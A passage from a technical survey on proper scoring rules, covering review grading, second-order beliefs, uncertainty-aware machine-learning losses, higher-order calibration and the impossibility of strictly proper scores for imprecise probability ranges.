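2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor's review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share of submissions for which the instructor agrees is the point's base rate.
3. The model reads the student's review and records "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned" for each point.
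4. The organiser counts "agree" as a probability of 1, "disagree" as 0 and "not mentioned" as the base rate, and applies a proper score to each point.

If the base case is correct in 80% of submissions, a student who hasn't checked it and says nothing is scored as if they had reported a probability of 0.8. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for reporting with certainty that the base case is correct, so the student does better by saying nothing.

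Wu and Hartline proved that the method is proper if the model misreads what the student wrote less than half the time. A badly chosen list of points doesn't give students a reason to lie, although it may score them on things that don't matter. The proof relies on the strong assumption that on each point a student is either certain or knows no more than the base rate. Lu and colleagues found that the reviews in their data fitted this pattern, but the version they tested doesn't allow for a student who writes that a step is "probably" right.

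Many proper scores fit this framework, and some rate reviews very differently from instructors. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the weighted sum of proper scores, one score for each point, that came closest to the instructors' marks. They used 516 reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes. The fitted scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructors' marks, compared with 0.29 for the better of two earlier proper scores that weren't fitted to them. The fitted scores gave heavy weight to points about whether a solution was correct and almost none to points about whether it was clearly written.

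## Can a forecaster be rewarded for saying how sure they are of a probability?

Ana knows her coin is fair. Ben knows nothing about his coin and thinks every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, but Ana's second-order belief is a single point at 0.5, while Ben's is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

### Why one toss is not enough

Suppose the organiser asks for the whole second-order belief and scores the report, Q, after one toss. Each possible report then has just two penalties, L(Q, heads) and L(Q, tails).

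1. If the chance of heads is p, the expected penalty is p × L(Q, heads) + (1 − p) × L(Q, tails).
2. A forecaster who is unsure of p averages this over their second-order belief. The result is m × L(Q, heads) + (1 − m) × L(Q, tails), where m is the mean of that belief.
3. Two forecasters with the same m therefore have the same expected penalty for every report, so any report that is best for one is also best for the other.

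Ana and Ben both have m = 0.5, so no score based on one toss can be strictly proper for second-order beliefs. A score can still be proper if, for example, the organiser applies squared error to the mean of the reported distribution. An honest report then gets the best expected score, but so does any other distribution with the same mean, so the organiser learns only what an ordinary forecast would have shown.

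The proof assumes that the organiser sees one outcome and takes one report, and that the forecaster averages over p. Each method that avoids the result drops one of these assumptions.

### What machine-learning losses reward

Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to train models to state how unsure they were of their own probabilities. They call randomness in the outcome *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance of the right probability *epistemic* uncertainty. Training adjusts a model to minimise a penalty, called the *loss*, so a well-trained model gives the reports that a penalty-minimising forecaster would choose. From about 2018, several groups trained models to output a second-order distribution and scored it against ordinary observed labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*,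 worked out what these losses reward.

The simplest of them draws a probability at random from the reported distribution, scores it with an ordinary rule such as squared error, and averages over the draws. With squared error, the average equals the squared error of the reported mean plus the variance of the report, so any spread raises the penalty. Ben expects a penalty of 0.333 if he reports his even spread and 0.25 if he pretends to know that the coin is fair. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with the logarithmic rule and every other convex one. A model trained this way on a few tosses outputs a distribution with no spread, located at the observed share of heads. After a single toss that lands heads, it predicts with certainty that the coin always lands heads.

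Designers counter this by adding a second term, which penalises the report for departing from an even spread. This term is λ times the logarithmic rule's divergence between the report and the even spread, and the designer chooses the number λ. The best report is now a compromise. With the logarithmic rule as the first term, its density at r is proportional to

r^(m/λ) × (1 − r)^((1 − m)/λ).

This formula depends only on m and λ, so Ana and Ben still have the same best report. The table gives the standard deviation of that report when m = 0.5. The standard deviations of their actual beliefs are 0 for Ana and 0.29 for Ben.

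| λ | Spread of best report, logarithmic rule | Spread of best report, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

How unsure the model appears therefore depends on the designer's choice of λ and scoring rule, and on the true probability. Under the logarithmic rule with λ = 0.1, a forecaster who knows that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5 does best to report a spread of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for one who knows that it is exactly 0.99. Near one half, a poor draw from the report adds little to the penalty, so the forecaster has less reason to concentrate the report. Bengs and colleagues interpret a wide report in this case as "knowing the prediction does not matter". More data doesn't remove the spread, because the loss adds the second term again for every training example. A model trained on a million tosses of a fair coin still reports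 the spread in the table.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same researchers asked whether any other loss could do better. They showed that large classes of losses are not proper, but conceded that their theorems "do not completely exclude existence". The three-line proof rules out strictly proper scores completely, since it applies to every formula. One of the researchers' theorems is too strong. It implies that a loss cannot even be proper if it varies continuously and is lower exactly when the report's mean gives a higher probability to what happened. For a coin, squared error applied to the mean meets both conditions, and it is proper.

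They say these losses fail because they compare a claim about probabilities with a single outcome, when they would need an observed probability. They argue that nobody could collect such data, because each case has one fixed true probability. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter can set up the random process and so know the correct probability. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, in which participants state a probability and then how confident they are that it is within three percentage points of the correct one. The experimenter draws a random number x. If x is no higher than the stated confidence, the participant's payment depends on whether the stated probability was within that range. Otherwise the participant gets a lottery with an x chance of winning.

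A participant who is 60% confident but claims 80% may miss out on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning and be left with a 60% chance of being accurate. One who claims too little confidence may get a lottery with worse odds than their own answer, so participants do best to report their confidence honestly. They also do best to state the probability they are most confident in. The forecaster with two equally trusted models, one giving 50% and the other 90%, would state 50% or 90%, because the average, 70%, is certain to be more than three points off whichever model is right.

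### What a second toss reveals

If Ana and Ben each toss their coin twice, Ana gives two heads a probability of 1/4, while Ben gives it 1/3, the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1.

| Result | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One head and one tail | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The organiser can ask for these three probabilities and apply any strictly proper rule for lists. Under the logarithmic rule, Ben expects a penalty of 1.099 for his own list and 1.155 for Ana's. The organiser can then calculate the variance of the second-order belief, which is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of heads on one toss. This is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 for Ben and 0 for Ana. In the same way, two forecasters who both say 70% for rain would give different probabilities of rain on both of two days, if the same unknown probability applied independently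 to each day. The one using long records would say 0.49, and the one using the two models would say 0.53. Even de Finetti could have accepted these questions, since anyone can check whether a coin landed heads twice.

With k tosses, the organiser can learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p to the power k, which are called the first k *moments* of the second-order belief. Suppose someone thinks the chance of heads is either 0.21 or 0.79, with even odds. This belief has the same mean and variance as Ben's and, because both are symmetric about one half, the same third moment, so the organiser can't tell them apart with three tosses. With four tosses, Ben gives four heads a probability of 0.200 and the other person gives 0.194, so the incentive to report the difference is very weak. All the moments together determine the second-order belief, but learning its finer details takes many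 tosses.

### Training models on pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train models on two independent answers to each question, with the ordinary logarithmic penalty. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. The paper compares this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know.

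After seeing one head, Ana still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, but Ben raises his probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Multiplying Ben's original probability by the increase gives 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, the variance of his belief. Johnson and colleagues prove that the same calculation works for models that are *calibrated* on pairs, meaning that pairs of answers occur as often as the model predicts. The resulting variance measures how much the true probabilities differ among questions the model cannot tell apart.

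They tested the method on images that many people had labelled, some of them ambiguous, and its variance estimates were better than those of several existing methods. In a simpler test, they trained several methods on a large data set from a pattern that was hard to fit in places. A group of separately trained models and a standard statistical method became confident where they were wrong. A model trained with one of the losses that Bengs and colleagues analysed stayed unsure where its predictions were good.

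Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend this to more than two answers. Their example is a model that looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans with this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans but always agree on the clear ones.

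A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the cases that receive the same second-order prediction, the true probabilities are spread as that prediction says. The model's estimate of how much randomness is inherent in the outcomes is then right on average over those cases. With k labels per case, a model can get the first k moments of that spread right. Two labels per case are enough to make the randomness estimate right on average if uncertainty is defined by squared error. As k increases, the gap from full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but one method for correcting an existing model needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k.

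*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, by Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), studies how many pairs are needed to check a model that states a mean and a variance. They measure the model's error by the average gap between the stated and actual mean, together with the average gap between the stated and actual average of p². From n pairs, their method estimates this error to within about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do better than 1/√n. Halving the uncertainty about the model's error therefore takes roughly four times as many pairs.

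The result applies to a model whose outputs have a little random noise added. Without noise or some other restriction, the estimate may never become accurate, however many pairs there are. For example, if a model gives every case a slightly different forecast, the data contain only one pair for each forecast. The noise makes it possible to combine evidence from similar forecasts.

All these methods need repeated outcomes drawn independently with the same unknown probability. A second doctor's label counts as a repeat if the forecast is about what a randomly chosen doctor would say, but not if it is about whether the patient recovers. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that health outcomes occur only once per patient. A particular election or a particular day's rain also happens only once. Two consecutive days don't count as repeats, because the weather may change between them and one storm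 can cover both. An organiser can group similar days, but the variance then describes the group, and the organiser has to decide which days are similar.

### Reporting before and after learning something

Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, need only one outcome, but they ask the forecaster to make decisions or reports at two times. In their example, someone assigns some probability to passing a pass-or-fail test before taking it. Afterwards, they have a better idea of how it went, but the experimenter doesn't see this information. The second-order belief is the person's distribution, before the test, over the probability of passing they will hold afterwards.

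Suppose Ana and Ben both think they have a 50% chance of passing. Ana expects to have no more idea after the test than before, and Ben expects to know for certain. The experimenter offers each a choice before the test:

- $6 for sure; or
- the right to choose after the test between $10 if they failed and $10 if they passed.

Ana takes the $6 because either bet will be worth only $5 to her after the test. Ben waits to choose a bet until after the test, because he expects to know then which one will win and collect $10. Their choices show the experimenter that their second-order beliefs differ before either has learned anything. Chambers and Lambert prove that for any two different second-order beliefs, there is a pair of menus that people holding those beliefs would choose between differently.

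An experimenter could offer many such choices, but asking for the whole belief and choosing on the person's behalf is quicker. Their protocol works as follows, with a top prize of $10:

1. Before the test, the person reports a distribution F for the probability of passing that they will hold afterwards.
2. The experimenter draws two amounts, A and B, independently and evenly between $0 and $10.
3. The experimenter uses F to work out how much the person should expect from the right to choose, after the test, between B for sure and $10 if they passed.
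4. If A is at least that much, the person gets A and the protocol ends. Otherwise the person takes the test and makes the choice.

With B = $5, the right to choose is worth $5 to Ana and $7.50 to Ben, who expects to take the $10 half the time and the $5 otherwise. If A is $6, the protocol stops for Ana and continues for Ben, as each would want.

A false report can lead the experimenter to make the wrong decision. The right to choose has a true value v(B) and a value w(B) implied by the report, both as fractions of the top prize. The decision is wrong when A falls between these values, and the average loss is (v − w)²/2. The loss is zero only if the two values agree for every B, in which case their slopes agree too. The slope of v at B is the probability that the person's later probability will be below B, so a report that causes no loss must match the whole distribution of that later probability.

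The incentives are weak, though. If Ben reports Ana's belief, he loses on average about 1% of the top prize, or 10 cents out of $10. Chambers and Lambert also prove that if the reported CDF is within ε of the true one everywhere, the loss is at most ε²/2 of the prize. This helps an experimenter whose form accepts only rough answers, but it means people have little to gain from thinking carefully.

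To learn the later probability as well, the experimenter asks for it after the test and makes that choice too on the person's behalf, revealing A and B only at the end. The payment can also be a fixed formula, averaged over all draws of A and B. With the prize set to 1, and x equal to 1 if the person passes and 0 otherwise, a person who reports F and later a probability q receives

½ ∫ (1 − w(B)²) dB + ∫ from 0 to q of x·w(B) dB + ∫ from q to 1 of B·w(B) dB,

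where the first integral runs from 0 to 1. The last two integrals form one of Schervish's mixtures of simple decisions, with weight w(B) at threshold B, so the later report is best when it is honest, even if the earlier one was not. The earlier report sets the weights. Chambers and Lambert assume that the person cares only about the average payment, but they note that paying in chances of winning a fixed prize removes this restriction.

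The method extends to tests with several possible grades if the experimenter also draws random weights for the grades. As with the energy score, this works because the distributions of all the weighted sums determine the joint distribution. If the person learns something privately on two occasions, the obvious extension fails because people with different beliefs can place the same value on every menu it offers. The experimenter needs a richer set of menus.

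The method is useful in studies of overconfidence. Someone may give a sensible probability of passing a test and still be wrong about how well they will be able to judge their performance. Asking for the probability before and after the test doesn't measure that expectation, but asking for the second-order belief does. The method does not help when the forecaster will learn nothing more. If Ben has an unknown coin and learns nothing before the toss, he is certain that his later probability will be 0.5, just as Ana is.

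### Why two ordinary scores do not work

A simpler design would score the later probability with squared error and score the earlier distribution against that probability with the CRPS. This works if one person forecasts someone else's later probability, since the forecaster can't change what the other person reports. If the same person gives both reports, they can change the later one to make the earlier one look accurate.

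Suppose someone honestly reports that their later probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and after the test they believe 0.9. If they then report y, they incur a squared-error divergence of (y − 0.9)² and a CRPS of (y³ + (1 − y)³)/3. The total penalty is 0.243 for the honest report of 0.9 and 0.163 for a report of 0.7, which minimizes it. A small misreport toward 0.5 barely changes the expected squared error but lowers the CRPS at a steady rate. Chambers and Lambert show that in any truthful scheme, the payment must make the reports at different times interact, as the weights w(B) do in their formula.

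*A Mechanism for Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs and the Inclination to Choose* (Karni, 2018) proposes a different mechanism, in which people directly state their beliefs about a set of prior or posterior probabilities. Karni also treats it as a way to measure how inclined people are to choose one alternative over another. Chambers and Lambert compare its structure to scoring a person's forecast of a probability that the same person later reports. Karni argues that this structure suits people whose choices depart from standard decision theory. Chambers and Lambert object that it isn't truthful, because the person would manipulate the later report. The objection applies wherever the payment for an early report depends on something the same person says later.

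### People who dislike unknown odds

Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one of unknown bias, even though both give heads an average probability of 0.5. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. It violates the assumption in the mean-only proof that the forecaster simply averages over p, so bets on a single outcome can reveal more than the mean. *Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs* (Bose and Daripa, 2017) builds a mechanism that uses ambiguity aversion, based on a model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji in which a person works out how good a bet would be under each possible probability, applies a curved function to each result, and then averages.

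For example, suppose the function is the square root and the bet pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Ana values this bet at $50. Ben averages the square root of 100p over all p and gets 6.67, which is the square root of 44.44. The bet is therefore worth $44.44 to him. This is his *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount he considers as good as the bet.

A single certainty equivalent doesn't separate the belief from the attitude to unknown odds, since a different curve with a different belief could also give $44.44. Bose and Daripa therefore vary the prizes slightly. As the payment on tails starts to rise from zero, the bet's value rises by 50 cents per extra dollar for Ana and about 89 cents for Ben, because the extra money helps in the cases that worry him, where heads is unlikely. For the payment on heads, the rate is 50 cents for Ana and 44 cents for Ben. These two rates define the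 tangent plane of the certainty equivalent as a function of the prizes, and they depend on the probabilities and their weights in different ways. The mechanism rewards people for reporting the plane truthfully, and Bose and Daripa prove that the plane is enough to identify both the possible probabilities and the weights.

The method depends on the model of ambiguity aversion being right. It also doesn't reveal how sure a forecaster is if they average over p. For that forecaster the function is a straight line, so the certainty equivalent depends only on the mean and the three-line proof applies again. The method doesn't apply to a forecaster who keeps a set of probabilities without weights, because they have no second-order distribution to report.

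### When the spread matters for a decision

Someone who averages over the possible values of a probability p needs only the mean to make a one-off choice. Suppose a ticket costs $5.50 and pays $10 if a coin lands heads. Ana and Ben both have a mean of 0.5 for the probability of heads, so each values the ticket at $5 and declines it.

If they can toss the coin once before deciding, the spread matters. Ana learns nothing from the toss and still declines. If Ben's coin lands heads, he raises his probability to 2/3, values the ticket at $6.67 and buys it, for an expected gain of $1.17. Heads comes up half the time, so the trial toss is worth about 58 cents to him and nothing to her. Chambers and Lambert note more generally that a probability is enough for static decisions, but problems in which information arrives over time also require a belief about what one will learn.

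Even then, more information has value only if it might change the action. Alice should carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is above 40%, so she gains nothing from finding out whether the 50% model or the 90% model is right. Someone who would cancel an outdoor wedding only if the probability of rain were above 80% would go ahead at 70% but cancel at 90%, so they could benefit from knowing which model is right.

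## Why can no ordinary score reward an honest range of probabilities?

Someone watches ten balls go into an urn and sees that three are red, but misses the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is then somewhere between 30% and 100%. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use this example to explain why a person might hold a range of probabilities. The person could assume that each of the other seven balls is equally likely to be red or not, which gives 65%, but nothing they saw supports that assumption.

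The philosopher James Joyce argues that a belief should be only as specific as the evidence behind it. On this view, a coin that has been tossed many times and landed heads half the time warrants a probability of 50%, while a coin we know nothing about warrants a range, perhaps 0–100%. Unlike Ben with his coin, a forecaster who holds the range 60–80% for rain has no weights on the probabilities within it, so she can't average them to get a mean.

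*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) points out that ranges can also come from sources that disagree, such as several weather stations. The forecaster can rule out reports outside the range but cannot rank those inside it. If the range for rain is 60% to 80%, for example, a report of 0.6 has a lower expected penalty under squared error than 0.5 at every probability in the range.

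### Scoring the more favourable end

If the forecaster cannot settle on a single number, the organiser can ask for both ends of the range. Seidenfeld and colleagues adapt squared error to such reports. The penalty is the square of the lower end if it stays dry, and the square of the gap between the upper end and 1 if it rains. When the two ends are equal, the penalty is the usual squared error.

An honest report of 60–80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. Widening the report to 50–90% lowers these penalties to 0.01 and 0.25. The vacuous report, 0–100%, gets a penalty of zero whether or not it rains, so every forecaster does best by reporting it, whatever they believe.

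The score is still useful for checking whether ranges are consistent, if the organiser compares only equally precise reports. Suppose someone gives dry, rain and snow a range of 10–35% each. These ranges are inconsistent, because if one outcome had a probability of 10%, the other two could add at most 70%, for a total of 80%. Their total penalty is 0.4425 whatever the weather. Consistent ranges of the same width, 25–50%, have a lower total penalty of 0.375.

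An obvious fix is to penalize wider ranges. The table uses reports centred on 50%, which receive the same penalty whether or not it rains.

| Report | No charge | Charge of a quarter of the width | Charge of the full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20–80% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 25–75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 45–55% | 0.2025 | 0.2275 | 0.3025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

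In each column, one of the five reports has the lowest penalty in any weather, so it is the best choice for every forecaster, whatever they believe. That report is 0–100% when the penalty adds nothing for width, 25–75% when it adds a quarter of the width, and 50% when it adds the full width. Adding a fifth of the width would make 20–80% the best report, but people who believe 0–100% or exactly 50% would then report 20–80% too.

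### Honesty under every probability in the range

Singh and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula would help, given a demanding definition of "proper". For every possible belief, the truthful report must have an expected penalty no higher than any other report's under each probability in the belief. The proof for rain takes three steps:

1. Consider a forecaster who holds 0–100%. This range includes certainty of rain and certainty of a dry day. The vacuous report must therefore have a penalty at least as low as any other report's if it rains, and also if it stays dry.
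2. Consider a forecaster who believes exactly 70%. The truthful report must do at least as well on average as the vacuous one, yet by step 1 it cannot do better in either kind of weather. Since this forecaster thinks both kinds possible, the two reports must have the same penalty if it rains and the same penalty if it stays dry.
3. Step 2 works for any belief that contains a probability strictly between 0 and 1, including 60–80%. All such reports therefore have the same two penalties as the vacuous report.

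Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper rule must be constant, but their argument allows one exception. A rule may give a higher penalty to a report of exactly 0% or 100% that turns out wrong, because a forecaster who is certain gives that outcome no chance. Even so, a forecaster who believes 70% has no reason to report 70% rather than 30%, so no rule is strictly proper in this sense.

An organiser could reply that the definition is too strict. It requires an honest report to be at least as good as every alternative under every probability in the range, even though a forecaster with a range often cannot rank two reports. A weaker requirement is that no other report should be a reasonable substitute for the honest one.

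### Two penalties for each report

The theorem that Seidenfeld and colleagues presented in 2011 and published in a journal in 2012 rules out even this weaker demand, under extra conditions on the score. It concerns a forecaster whose belief about one event is a range that includes its endpoints, and it assumes that:

- the penalty is a single real number;
- the penalty changes continuously as the ends of the reported range move;
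- a forecaster who has a single probability minimises the expected penalty;
- between two reports, a forecaster may choose one whose penalty is no higher than the other's in either weather, and must not choose one whose penalty is higher in both.

No strictly proper rule meets these conditions, because, as with second-order beliefs, a report affects the forecaster only through two penalties, one for each kind of weather.

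Suppose the organiser scores precise reports by squared error and needs two penalties for the report 60–80%. Let the penalty for rain be 0.09, the same as for a precise report of 70%, which has a penalty of 0.49 on a dry day. There are three possibilities for the range's dry-day penalty:

- If it is below 0.49, a forecaster who believes exactly 70% does better by claiming the range.
- If it is above 0.49, a forecaster who holds the range does at least as well in any weather by claiming exactly 70%.
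- If it is 0.49, the two reports are interchangeable and nobody has a reason to choose the honest one.

Changing the range's penalty for rain doesn't help. Precise reports have rain penalties that run continuously from 0 to 1, so any penalty in that interval matches one of theirs. A negative penalty would lead forecasters who are certain of rain to report the range, and a penalty above 1 would make a precise report of 0% at least as good whether or not it rains.

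Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give a more general proof, which needs only the penalty for rain. Imagine moving the report from 20–60% to 40–80% by two routes. One raises the lower end first and passes through 40–60%. The other raises the upper end first and passes through 20–80%. The penalty for rain changes continuously along both routes, so some report on one route has the same rain penalty as a different report on the other. Of these two reports, the one with the lower dry-day penalty is at least as good in any weather, so someone who honestly holds the other has no reason to say so. (If the two end reports have equal rain penalties, the argument applies to them directly.)

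This version allows infinite penalties and drops the assumption that people with a single probability minimise the expected penalty. It also shows that an organiser gains little by allowing the penalty to jump in a few places, because it would have to jump somewhere in every region of possible ranges, however small.

An ordinary score can reward an honest single probability because single probabilities form a line. Moving along the line lowers the penalty for one kind of weather and raises it for the other, so different beliefs favour different points. A range has two ends that can move separately, and two penalties can't vary in enough ways to make each range the best choice for the people who hold it. Seidenfeld and colleagues get around this by comparing two penalties in order of priority, and Singh and colleagues by choosing the scoring rule at random.

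### When accuracy is the only aim

Philosophers have used the same mathematics to ask what people should believe, even when no organiser is paying them for forecasts. In 1998 Joyce proposed judging the rationality of beliefs by their accuracy, meaning how close they come to the truth, so that the penalty measures a belief's inaccuracy. De Finetti had shown that for any inconsistent probabilities, some consistent ones score better whatever happens. On this view, his result gives people a reason to obey the laws of probability.

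Joyce also thinks that unspecific evidence can call for a range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the two views conflict because six conditions that together express them cannot all be true.

| Condition | What it requires | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | Inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true | Nobody in this dispute |
| Imprecision | A belief is a set of probabilities | Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew |
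| Quantifiability | Inaccuracy is a single number | Joyce; Seidenfeld and colleagues, for elicitation |
| Continuity | Similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate | Nobody in this dispute |
| Admissibility | If a belief counts as rational, so does any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth | Nobody in this dispute |
| Strict Immodesty | A rational person finds only their own belief rational | Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler |

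Strict Immodesty is the counterpart of strict propriety. The positions of Joyce, Leitgeb and Pettigrew come from conversations that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report, so the table may simplify them.

### A precise match for every range

Miriam Schoenfield used accuracy to argue against the view that unspecific evidence requires a range of probabilities. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, restate her argument with a coin from a factory that makes coins of almost any bias. They assume that a measure of accuracy gives every belief a number between 0 and 1, agrees with an acceptable measure for precise beliefs, and depends only on how the coin lands. They also assume that no consistent belief is beaten, meaning that no other belief is at least as accurate in every outcome and more accurate in some. It follows that for any range of probabilities for heads, some precise probability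 is as accurate as the range if the coin lands heads and also if it lands tails. The reasoning is the same as in the example with penalties of 0.09 and 0.49.

Schoenfield concludes that accuracy can never require someone to hold a range, because some precise belief is certain to be just as accurate. This doesn't make the range irrational, since the two beliefs are equally accurate.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept the tie, so they give up Strict Immodesty. Joyce had defended that condition by arguing that a belief undermines itself if it makes some other belief look more accurate. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler answer that his argument rules out thinking another belief better, but not thinking it equally good. They therefore require only that a rational person's own belief be among those the person finds rational.

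Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add some plausible conditions, such as that including probabilities further from the truth cannot make a belief more accurate. They prove that any remaining measure scores a set of probabilities as if it were a single probability between the set's lowest and highest. For example, the measure could be the squared error of the set's midpoint. The beliefs 50% and 0–100% would then be equally accurate whatever happened, despite their different widths. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concede that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants honest reports.

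They don't regard this as a defect in a theory of rational belief, because they think ranges reflect the quality of evidence. Suppose Alison, a historian, knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs are equally accurate, but Alison has better evidence.

### Unknown dice

Berger and Das argue that the tie no longer holds when a belief covers several outcomes. They also assume that a belief's overall accuracy depends only on the accuracy of its parts, such as the range it gives to each face of a die. Someone who knows nothing about a die might give each face 0–100%. By the earlier result, that range is as accurate as the same precise number r for every face.

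Suppose a score rates the vacuous belief as accurate as giving probability r to every face, with the same r for any die. On a four-sided die, those probabilities are consistent only if r is 1/4, and on a five-sided die, only if r is 1/5. Since r cannot be both, on at least one of the dice the vacuous belief is only as accurate as an inconsistent list of probabilities, and some consistent list beats it.

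For example, suppose squared error measures accuracy and r is 1/4. On the five-sided die, the vacuous belief has a total penalty of 0.8125 whichever face comes up, while giving each face 20% has a penalty of 0.80. If r is the midpoint, 1/2, the vacuous belief has a penalty of 1 on the four-sided die, compared with 0.75 for giving each face 25%. If this is right, evidence cannot break a tie in favor of the range, because the precise belief is more accurate.

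The weak point is the assumption that accuracy depends only on the separate ranges. Someone who knows nothing about a die still knows that the chances of its faces add up to 100%, and scoring each face separately ignores this. In a similar example from Berger and Das, a belief gives both heads and tails a range of 20–80% and contains only pairs of probabilities that add up to 100%. Adding the inconsistent pair of 80% for heads and 80% for tails doesn't change either range, so it doesn't change the score. They propose to exclude such sets by separately requiring every member of a set to be a belief that some evidence could justify. They keep the original assumption because it seems natural and works for precise beliefs. A defender of ranges who rejects the assumption needs a way to score the set as a whole.

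### Inaccuracy without a single number

Joyce avoids this problem by no longer requiring a score to be a single number. One option is to give a range of probabilities a range of penalties. Under squared error, the belief 60–80% gets a penalty of 0.04 to 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 to 0.64 if it stays dry, while the belief 70% gets 0.09 and 0.49, respectively. Since 0.09 lies between 0.04 and 0.16, neither belief is clearly more accurate if it rains.

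Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the reasoning would also apply to precise beliefs. A person may correctly believe that it often rains in Seattle and wrongly believe that Munich is in northern Germany. Combining the inaccuracies of these two beliefs into one total requires weights that depend on what the person cares about. If this is a reason to stop measuring inaccuracy with numbers, then Joyce also loses the accuracy arguments for the laws of probability.

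Berger and Das show that the problem remains even if accuracy isn't measured with numbers. Their argument compares a belief that gives heads and tails 20–80% each with one that gives them 50% each. Each belief treats heads and tails alike, so its accuracy is the same however the coin lands. If one were more accurate than the other when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when it landed tails. The other would then be beaten however the coin landed, which shouldn't happen to a consistent belief. The two must therefore be equally accurate or impossible to compare. So the range is permissible on grounds of accuracy but never required, at least for beliefs that treat all outcomes alike.

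### Accepting some misreporting

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, accepts the impossibility theorem but still defends continuous, real-valued scores. Standard methods for training a neural network need a penalty that changes smoothly, so a network that outputs ranges needs such a score.

Konek scores a belief by the bets it endorses. A belief can endorse bets that lose or fail to endorse bets that win. For contracts that pay 1 if it rains, offered at every price from 0 to 1, the range 60–80% endorses buying below 0.60, selling above 0.80, and neither in between. If endorsing a losing bet counts three times as much as missing a winning one, the penalty is, in suitable units, three quarters of the squared error of the end nearer the truth plus one quarter of the squared error of the other end.

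Under this rule, a report of 60–80% has a penalty of 0.07 if it rains and 0.43 if it stays dry. A report of 50–90% has penalties of 0.07 and 0.39, so a forecaster who believes 60–80% does at least as well by reporting 50–90%. The rule also fails for precise beliefs. For reports centred on 50%, the penalties match the middle column of the table on width, so 25–75% has a lower penalty than 50% whether or not it rains. Berger and Das raise this objection to an earlier measure of Konek's, which has the same form.

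Konek replies that misreporting of this kind can be useful. Some forecasters are so afraid of error that their ranges are too wide to guide a decision, and a score could push them towards narrower reports. Public health officials might instead choose a score that makes experts more cautious. But such scores don't help an organiser who wants to know how unsure the forecaster is. Under the rule above, a report of 50–90% could come from someone who holds 60–80% or from someone who believes exactly 75%.

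## What other ways are there to elicit a range of probabilities?

The impossibility proof assumes that each report gets a single real-valued penalty, and that a forecaster with a range of probabilities has no way to choose between two reports when each does better in a different kind of weather. Five proposals drop one or more of these assumptions or require only something weaker than strict propriety.

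Several of these methods rely on *worst-case reasoning*, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin. The forecaster works out each report's expected penalty at every probability in the range and chooses the report whose highest expected penalty is lowest. Suppose the range for rain is 60–80% and the penalty is squared error. A report of 70% has its highest expected penalty, 0.25, if the probability of rain is 60%. A report of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24 if the probability is 60% and 0.20 if it is 80%. Any other report has an expected penalty above 0.24 if the probability is 60%, so a worst-case reasoner reports 60%, and the organiser never learns that the range extends to 80%.

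### Two scores in order of priority

Seidenfeld and colleagues score the lower end of the range, x, and the upper end, y, separately instead of using a single number.

| | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end x | (1 − x)² | 1 + x² |
| Upper end y | 1 + (1 − y)² | y² |

These penalties are squared errors plus an extra 1, which applies on dry days for the lower end and on rainy days for the upper end. The extra 1 doesn't depend on the report, so someone with a single probability still does best to state it as both ends. But it changes which probability is worst for someone who plans for the worst case. For the lower end, dry days bring the larger penalty, so the worst probability in the range is always the lowest, 60%. The expected penalty there is 1 + x² − 1.2x, which is smallest at x = 0.6. For the upper end, rainy days bring the larger penalty, so the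 worst probability is 80% and the best report is y = 0.8.

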